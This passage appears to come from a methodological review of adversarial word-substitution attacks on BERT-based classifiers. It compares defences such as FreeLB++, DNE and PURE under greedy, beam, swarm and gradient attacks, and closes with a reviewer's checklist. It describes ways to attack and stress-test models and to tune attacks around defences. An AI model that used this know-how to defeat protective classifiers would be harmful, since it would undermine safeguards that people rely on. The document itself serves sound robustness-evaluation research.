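| PGD-K | 24.8% | 26.7% | 39.4% |
| MixADA | 37.5% | 36.4% | 39.1% |
| RanMASK | 37.9% | 45.0% | 49.5% |
| FreeLB++ | 51.5% | 55.9% | 41.8% |

MixADA trains on texts produced by an attack and on blends of training examples. PGD-K shifts the word vectors during training in the direction that increases the model's error, within a small limit. MixADA leads PGD-K by 12.7 points under TextFooler and trails it by 0.3 under BERT-Attack. MixADA's lead therefore disappears under BERT-Attack, but a difference of three stories in a thousand is too small to show that PGD-K is better there.

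The ranking of FreeLB++ and RanMASK reverses more clearly. FreeLB++ also shifts word vectors during training but removes the limit on the total shift. It leads RanMASK by 13.6 points under TextFooler and trails it by 7.7 under BERT-Attack, and both differences exceed sampling error. Both attacks use greedy search, so the type of search can't explain the reversal, but their different substitute words might.

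The per-input worst case can be no higher than the lowest figure in each row, which is 41.8% for FreeLB++ and 37.9% for RanMASK. These limits do not establish which defence ranks higher, because TextFooler and BERT-Attack might succeed on mostly the same stories under one defence and mostly different stories under the other.

Li and colleagues also show how much the ranking of defences depends on whether they can train with the attacker's synonym list. In the main tests, defences that train on synonyms had to use a different list, and DNE, SAFER and ASCC kept 28.7%, 31.8% and 28.2% accuracy under TextFooler. With the attacker's list, they kept 44.9%, 46.6% and 39.0%. Simple training on attack texts kept 38.6%, well above all three in the first case, but about level with ASCC and below DNE and SAFER in the second.

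The form of the output can also change the ranking. SAFER kept 31.8% when it averaged the raw class scores over many altered copies, but 78.6% when it took a majority vote, which would put it far ahead of FreeLB++. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the difficulty of guiding a search with votes, and recommend averaging when testing whether a defence works. A ranking that mixed voting and averaging defences would partly measure how well they hid the scores from the search.

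DNE's rank also varies widely in the tests by Wang and colleagues. On MRPC, a paraphrase-detection dataset, it ranked first of eleven models under TextFooler (21.97% accuracy) and PWWS (19.19%), but ninth under TextBugger (4.70%). All three attacks use greedy search. The drop under TextBugger is probably because that attack can misspell words as well as replace them, while DNE prepares the model for synonyms.

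Averaging over attacks hides this weakness. Wang and colleagues' own defence, PURE, removes the direction in which a text's word representations vary most. On MRPC, its accuracy was 17.22%, 16.29% and 18.55% under the three attacks. Accuracy under the union is at most 4.70% for DNE and 16.29% for PURE, even though both lost an average of about 79% of their clean accuracy.

### Defence studies that include swarm or genetic search

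Zhu, Gu and colleagues tested whether their defence, geometry-aware adversarial training (GAT), also works against attacks that are not greedy. GAT takes texts that fooled a model and undoes the last substitution, which usually restores the correct label but leaves the text close to the point where the label flips. It then shifts the word vectors of these texts and the originals during training. One version uses FGM, which makes a single shift, and others use FreeLB++ with several steps.

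They attacked BERT models on the 872 sentences of SST-2's development set. FastGA is a faster version of the genetic attack.

| Defence | TextFooler | Particle swarm | FastGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 23.9% | 39.2% |
| DNE | 26.5% | 17.3% | 43.9% |
| Training on attack texts | 46.7% | 31.4% | 43.2% |
| FreeLB++, 50 steps | 45.5% | 38.4% | 49.2% |
| GAT with FGM | 45.8% | 29.9% | 46.7% |
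| GAT with FreeLB++, 30 steps | 52.5% | 39.7% | 53.7% |

FreeLB++ and GAT with FGM perform almost equally under TextFooler, but FreeLB++ leads by 8.5 points under particle swarm search, which is well beyond sampling error. An evaluator who ran only TextFooler would have no reason to prefer FreeLB++ and might choose GAT with FGM because it trains faster.

The strongest version of GAT comes first under all three attacks, but its lead over FreeLB++ falls from 7.0 points under TextFooler to 1.3 under the swarm, a difference that could easily be chance. GAT with FGM trails FreeLB++ under both the swarm and genetic attacks, and under the swarm it also does slightly worse than simple training on attack texts. Zhu and colleagues conclude that GAT consistently outperforms other defences against these two attacks, but their results support this only for the strongest version.

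Whether DNE ranks above or below undefended BERT depends on the attack. DNE is 6.3 points less accurate under TextFooler and 6.6 points less accurate under the particle swarm attack, but 4.7 points more accurate under FastGA. The FastGA difference is only just larger than the sampling error.

These results don't isolate the effect of the search, because the standard versions of the three attacks also differ in their substitutes or constraints. The swarm may also have run only briefly, since it averaged 322 queries against undefended BERT, while Yoo and colleagues' swarm averaged about 2,000 per success on short film reviews.

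Bouri and Saoud compared five defences on two kinds of network and two datasets, using PWWS, a genetic attack and particle swarm search on 1,000 inputs from each dataset. For every combination of network and dataset, the defences ranked in the same order under all three attacks, apart from one tie. Each attack had its own source of substitutes, so changing both the search and the substitutes does not necessarily reverse a ranking.

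The size of the gaps did change. These are the after-attack accuracies for the two leading defences on IMDB with a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns of words:

| Defence | PWWS | Genetic | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth Bound Matrix | 76.3% | 76.6% | 84.3% |
| IBP | 75.9% | 76.0% | 75.9% |

The Growth Bound Matrix defence leads IBP by less than a percentage point under two attacks and by 8.4 points under the swarm. Under the union of the attacks, its accuracy can be at most 76.3% and IBP's at most 75.9%, so its large lead under the swarm is poor evidence that it is more robust than IBP.

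The swarm did unusually badly against the Growth Bound Matrix. On IMDB, accuracy with this defence was about 8 points higher under the swarm than under PWWS, while accuracy with each of the other four defences varied by at most 3.3 points between attacks. The defence penalises large changes in the network's outputs, so the swarm may have had little variation in the score to guide its search. Rerunning the swarm on raw class scores would test this. The substitutes from HowNet may also have done less damage to this model.

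Another table in the study shows why it is risky to combine results from different experiments. For BERT models on IMDB under TextFooler, Bouri and Saoud list many of the same figures as Li and colleagues, including 10.3% for no defence and 45.3% for FreeLB++. But they give SAFER 9.5%, which is worse than no defence, while TextDefender gives it 39.5%, the second-best result in its table, even though both used an attack called TextFooler on the same dataset.

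### A gradient-based attack on six defences

None of these studies runs greedy, beam and swarm search on several defences in a single search space, so they provide no direct evidence for a reversal like the one between A and B. *TEXTGRAD* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) comes closest by comparing two searches that choose from the same candidate words.

The TextGrad attack needs access to the model's weights. It assigns each position in the text a probability of being changed, and each candidate word a probability of being used there. It then draws sample texts from these probabilities, calculates how changing the probabilities would affect the model's error, and adjusts them accordingly. Unlike ranked greedy search, it can therefore choose positions and words together.

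Hou and colleagues compared TextGrad with a greedy attack that uses the same candidates in a ranked search. The two attacks differ in more than their search method, because TextGrad also favours fluent texts, and its limit applies to tokens (words or pieces of words) while the greedy attack's limit applies to whole words.

They ran both attacks on six defended BERT models for RTE, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The attack success rates were:

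| Defence | Greedy, same candidates | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|
| ASCC | 55.03% | 67.46% |
| PGD | 58.60% | 71.51% |
| Training on attack texts | 63.86% | 80.12% |
| FreeLB | 68.88% | 78.06% |
| InfoBERT | 71.35% | 82.58% |
| MixADA | 73.46% | 87.04% |

TextGrad succeeded more often than greedy search against all six defences, by between 9 and 16 points. Only one pair of defences changed places in the ranking. Training on attack texts looks 5.0 points more robust than FreeLB under greedy search, but 2.1 points less robust under TextGrad.

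The reversal is weak evidence because the test was small. With 166 attacked pairs for the model trained on attack texts and 196 for FreeLB, the sampling error on the difference between them is about ±10 points under the greedy attack and ±8 under TextGrad. The order also depends on the robustness measure. The model trained on attack texts had 60 pairs survive the greedy attack and 33 survive TextGrad, compared with 61 and 43 for FreeLB. If both models faced the same test set, FreeLB had the higher after-attack accuracy under both searches, so the order did not reverse.

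Training against one attack produced a much larger reversal. On SST-2, Hou and colleagues trained one BERT model on TextFooler's texts and another on TextGrad's, then tested both with four attacks:

| Test attack | Accuracy after training on TextFooler | Accuracy after training on TextGrad |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 49.70% | 33.94% |
| TextGrad | 16.03% | 50.58% |
| BERT-Attack | 20.81% | 27.62% |
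| BAE | 19.82% | 41.13% |

Each model does best against the attack it trained on. The model trained on TextGrad does better against the two attacks that neither model trained on. However, those attacks take their substitutes from a masked language model, as TextGrad does, so their texts may resemble TextGrad's more than TextFooler's. TextGrad training gives lower clean accuracy, at 80.40% compared with 88.16% for TextFooler training. Under the union of the four attacks, accuracy can be at most 16.03% for the model trained on TextFooler and 27.62% for the one trained on TextGrad.

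## Checking a published robustness claim

Most defence papers report accuracy under a few standard attacks, and a reviewer has to decide how well those figures support the claim of robustness. PURE, a defence that Wang and colleagues published in 2025, is a useful example because its evaluation is broader than most and detailed enough to check.

### How PURE works

PURE stands for Purified Representation. BERT turns each token of a text into a vector, and these vectors tend to share one dominant direction. Wang and colleagues think that this direction mostly reflects common words and patterns that attackers can exploit. PURE finds it separately for each text and removes it from every token. If the rows of the matrix X are the token vectors and v is a vector of length 1 in the dominant direction, the step is

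X ← X − (Xv)vᵀ.

For example, if a text has two tokens with the vectors (4, 1) and (2, −2), the dominant direction is the first axis, and removing it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −2). The model then passes the token vectors through an attention step with no trainable parameters, averages them and classifies the text. Training does not require altered texts.

The usual way to find v is a singular value decomposition (SVD). To save time, PURE approximates the SVD by first multiplying X by a matrix of random numbers, which has eight columns in the chosen setting.

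### The main result

These are the accuracies for BERT on SST-2:

| Model | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.09% | 6.32% | 30.37% | 13.78% |
| ALS | 91.32% | 18.07% | 42.39% | 22.19% |
| Attention step only | 91.98% | 16.09% | 40.20% | 21.75% |
| Component removal only | 91.71% | 10.27% | 35.15% | 16.75% |
| PURE (both steps) | 90.88% | 30.37% | 47.17% | 36.02% |

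Of the 1,821 test sentences, PURE classifies 22 fewer correctly before an attack and 438 more correctly under TextFooler. The gain under attack is 24 percentage points, about ten times the sampling error. The attack success rates of 67.02% and 66.59% fit the two entries of 30.37%, so the repeated figure is probably not a copying mistake.

Wang and colleagues present component removal as the core of the defence, but alone it adds only 4 points under TextFooler, while the attention step alone adds 10. Together they add far more than the sum of the two gains. The result is therefore better evidence that the combination works than that the explanation about a dominant direction is correct.

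### Strengths of the evaluation

Wang and colleagues compare PURE with nine earlier defences on six classification datasets. PURE has the highest after-attack accuracy in 15 of the 18 combinations of dataset and attack, and the second highest in the other three. DNE beats PURE under two attacks on MRPC, but does badly there under TextBugger. Wang and colleagues also compare PURE with two other defences on two commonsense reasoning datasets, using only the TextFooler attack. PURE raises accuracy from 3.68% to 11.62% on one dataset and from 3.28% to 7.61% on the other.

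The attacks cover full test sets, except for the two reasoning datasets, whose test labels are not public. DNE may have been tested on only part of CR, a set of customer reviews, because its four accuracies there fit a test on 364 reviews but not on all 376. Readers can make checks like this because the tables for the six classification datasets give clean accuracy, after-attack accuracy, attack success rate and average queries for every defence and attack. PURE is only slightly slower than ordinary BERT, taking 1.2 times as long to train and 1.1 times as long to classify a text.

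An appendix adds tests in which models are trained on one dataset and attacked on another. The two film-review sets, MR and SST-2, are a poor choice because both draw on the same collection of Rotten Tomatoes sentences. All eleven models are more accurate on SST-2 after training on MR than after training on SST-2 itself, so the MR training data probably contains some SST-2 test sentences.

Wang and colleagues also tried PURE on 13 models of different types and sizes. Accuracy under attack rose in 37 of 39 comparisons, and both exceptions involve Qwen2.5, a small generative language model with 494 million parameters:

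| Qwen2.5 on SST-2 | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93.47% | 5.66% | 34.71% | 16.91% |
| PURE, one component removed | 91.43% | 9.06% | 34.27% | 16.91% |
| PURE, three removed | 91.16% | 13.18% | 39.81% | 21.86% |
| PURE, five removed | 87.64% | 13.73% | 39.32% | 23.56% |

The standard version helps only under TextFooler, by 3.4 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that generative models spread the relevant information over several components, and removing three components does work better. They tested no models above one billion parameters and say the benefit for larger models is unknown.

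### What the evaluation leaves untested

TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS all use greedy search with word ranking, so a classifier's results against these three attacks are weak evidence of its robustness to combinations of changes that this kind of search misses.

Wang and colleagues explain that TextAttack has limited support for methods newer than 2021, so they chose three established attacks that other defence papers also use. This explains the absence of recent attacks, but TextAttack also includes beam search and particle swarm search, which both predate 2021. An evaluator can select beam search with a single option in a TextAttack command, without changing the substitutes or constraints.

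Wang and colleagues speculate that the randomised SVD's unpredictable results make effective attacks harder to construct. If so, some of the measured gain could come from noise in the score that guides the search. They also suggest that the randomness acts as regularisation during training, which could make the model itself more robust.

The appendices contain some evidence on this. More random columns should bring the approximation closer to the exact SVD, so the output should vary less between queries. On SST-2, after-attack accuracy changes as follows:

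| Method | TextFooler | TextBugger | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 random columns | 30.37% | 47.17% | 36.02% |
| 16 random columns | 27.84% | 48.54% | 31.96% |
| 32 random columns | 25.70% | 45.80% | 31.91% |
| Exact SVD | 24.49% | 44.59% | 30.20% |

Under TextFooler and PWWS, accuracy falls as the approximation improves, which is consistent with noise hampering the search. But each row appears to come from a separately trained model, and there are no repeat runs, so the differences could also come from variation between training runs. The exact version still beats all nine earlier defences under all three attacks, so test-time noise is unlikely to explain most of the gain on SST-2.

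On MRPC, the results for the exact version conflict. In one table, its accuracy under TextFooler is 3.86%, compared with 17.22% for the randomised version. The accuracies in that table imply that the exact version reduces BERT's average proportional loss under the three attacks by 2.8 points, but the table of running times lists a reduction of 13.66. The exact version also has much lower clean accuracy (75.77% against 82.20%), which suggests that its training went worse. A reviewer can't use this comparison to isolate the effect of noise during an attack.

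The choice of settings may also overstate PURE's robustness. An appendix compares seven combinations of the number of random columns and a scaling factor in the attention step. The chosen combination has the best result under TextFooler, and its figures are identical to the main SST-2 results, so the comparison used the test set. If the settings were chosen from this comparison, 30.37% is the best of seven attempts, while the other defences ran with their default settings. With eight columns, changing the factor from 1.5 to 1.0 or 2.0 lowers accuracy to 23.28% or 20.48%, much closer to ALS's 18.07%. The worst combination has 17.46% accuracy, still 11 points above undefended BERT.

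Wang and colleagues also acknowledge in the appendices that an attacker who knows about PURE might get round it by looking for changes that affect only the components PURE keeps. They call testing such attacks a critical next step, but report no such test in the main text or the appendices. They also don't report using beam or swarm search, a fixed random seed during the attack, averaged scores or temperature correction.

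### Extra tests and their cost

The first test should measure how much the score varies when PURE receives the same sentence repeatedly. If the dominant direction stands out clearly enough that eight random columns recover it almost exactly every time, the noise is negligible and the evaluator can skip the averaging.

The query counts below are estimates for SST-2, where PURE classifies 1,655 sentences correctly before the TextFooler attack and 553 of them correctly after it. The greedy estimates use TextFooler's reported average of 134 queries against PURE. The beam and swarm estimates are upper limits for a 17-word sentence with ten replaceable words and 20 permitted substitutes for each.

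| Test | Sentences | Queries to PURE |
|---|---|---|
| Send each sentence 100 times to measure noise | 100 | 10,000 |
| TextFooler with temperature correction | 1,655 | About 220,000 |
| TextFooler with a fixed random seed | 1,655 | About 220,000 per seed |
| TextFooler with scores averaged over 25 draws | 1,655 | About 5.5 million |
| Beam search, width 8 | 553 | At most 4.1 million |
| Particle swarm search, 60 particles and 20 rounds | 553 | At most 133 million |

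Temperature correction guards against probabilities that are too extreme to guide the search. Wang and colleagues suggest in passing that PURE reduces overconfidence, but they give no figures for it. Fitting the temperature takes only one query per validation sentence, or 872 in total.

For the fixed-seed test, the program must use the same random matrix for every query so that a given text always gets the same score. The evaluator should repeat the test with a few different matrices and try each successful text on fresh random draws, since the text may have fooled only one version of the model. The successes from the original TextFooler run also need to be tried on fresh draws. Testing all 1,102 of them on 100 draws each takes about 110,000 queries and could raise PURE's accuracy if some succeeded only because of a lucky draw.

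Beam and swarm search should use TextFooler's substitutes and constraints, and follow the corrected score. TextAttack's documentation page *Benchmarking Search Algorithms for Generating NLP Adversarial Examples* advises against comparing the library's ready-made attacks directly.

At a thousand queries a second, beam search on PURE's survivors would take at most 70 minutes and swarm search at most 37 hours. A fair comparison also needs the survivors for ALS and undefended BERT, which would raise the maximum for swarm search to just under three days.

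### Results that would confirm or weaken the claim

The paper claims that PURE makes BERT more robust and that it does so better than earlier defences. The second claim is easier to overturn. On SST-2, PURE's lead over ALS under TextFooler is 224 sentences, so it would disappear if the extra tests broke 224 more sentences for PURE than for ALS. The gain over undefended BERT would disappear only if they broke 438 more for PURE than for BERT.

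Accuracy close to 30% after temperature correction and with a fixed seed would show that the original TextFooler result did not depend on a poor score. If PURE then kept a clear lead when every input broken by at least one of the searches is counted as broken, both claims would be much stronger. PURE's accuracy could fall considerably without changing this conclusion. For example, 20% for PURE, 10% for ALS and 2% for undefended BERT would mean that the original tests overstated PURE's robustness but ranked the three models correctly.

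A fall to about 24% with a fixed seed would suggest that noise had added about 6 points and that the real gain was smaller but still substantial. If PURE fell to ALS's level or below, the claim that it beats earlier defences would fail. If it fell close to undefended BERT, the original attacks had mostly failed to find existing mistakes. The ranking would also be weaker if results varied by several points between training runs, so the evaluator should train each model at least three times, with settings chosen on validation data.

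Until someone runs these tests, the size of PURE's advantage is uncertain, but none of the published results shows that the defence fails.

### A reviewer's checklist

1. **Figures:** Do clean accuracy, after-attack accuracy and attack success rate agree with one another, and do they cover the same inputs?
2. **Sample:** Is the difference between defences larger than the sampling error and the variation between training runs?
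3. **Settings:** Did the developers choose them on validation data and tune the competing defences equally well?
4. **Target:** Did each attack query the complete defended system, or did the evaluators reuse texts that had fooled another model?
5. **Search:** Do the attacks use different search methods, or only different substitutes?
6. **Search space:** Did every search and defence face the same substitutes and constraints, and did people check the altered texts?
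7. **Budget:** Had accuracy stopped falling when the search ended?
8. **Score:** Could extreme confidence, randomness or voting have misled the search?
9. **Adaptation:** Did anyone design an attack around the way this defence works?
10. **Combined result:** Is there a per-input worst case, or an outcome for every input from which to calculate it?
11. **Explanation:** Does the component that supposedly provides the robustness still help when tested alone?
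12. **Omissions:** Is a test that seems to be missing in the appendices or the code?
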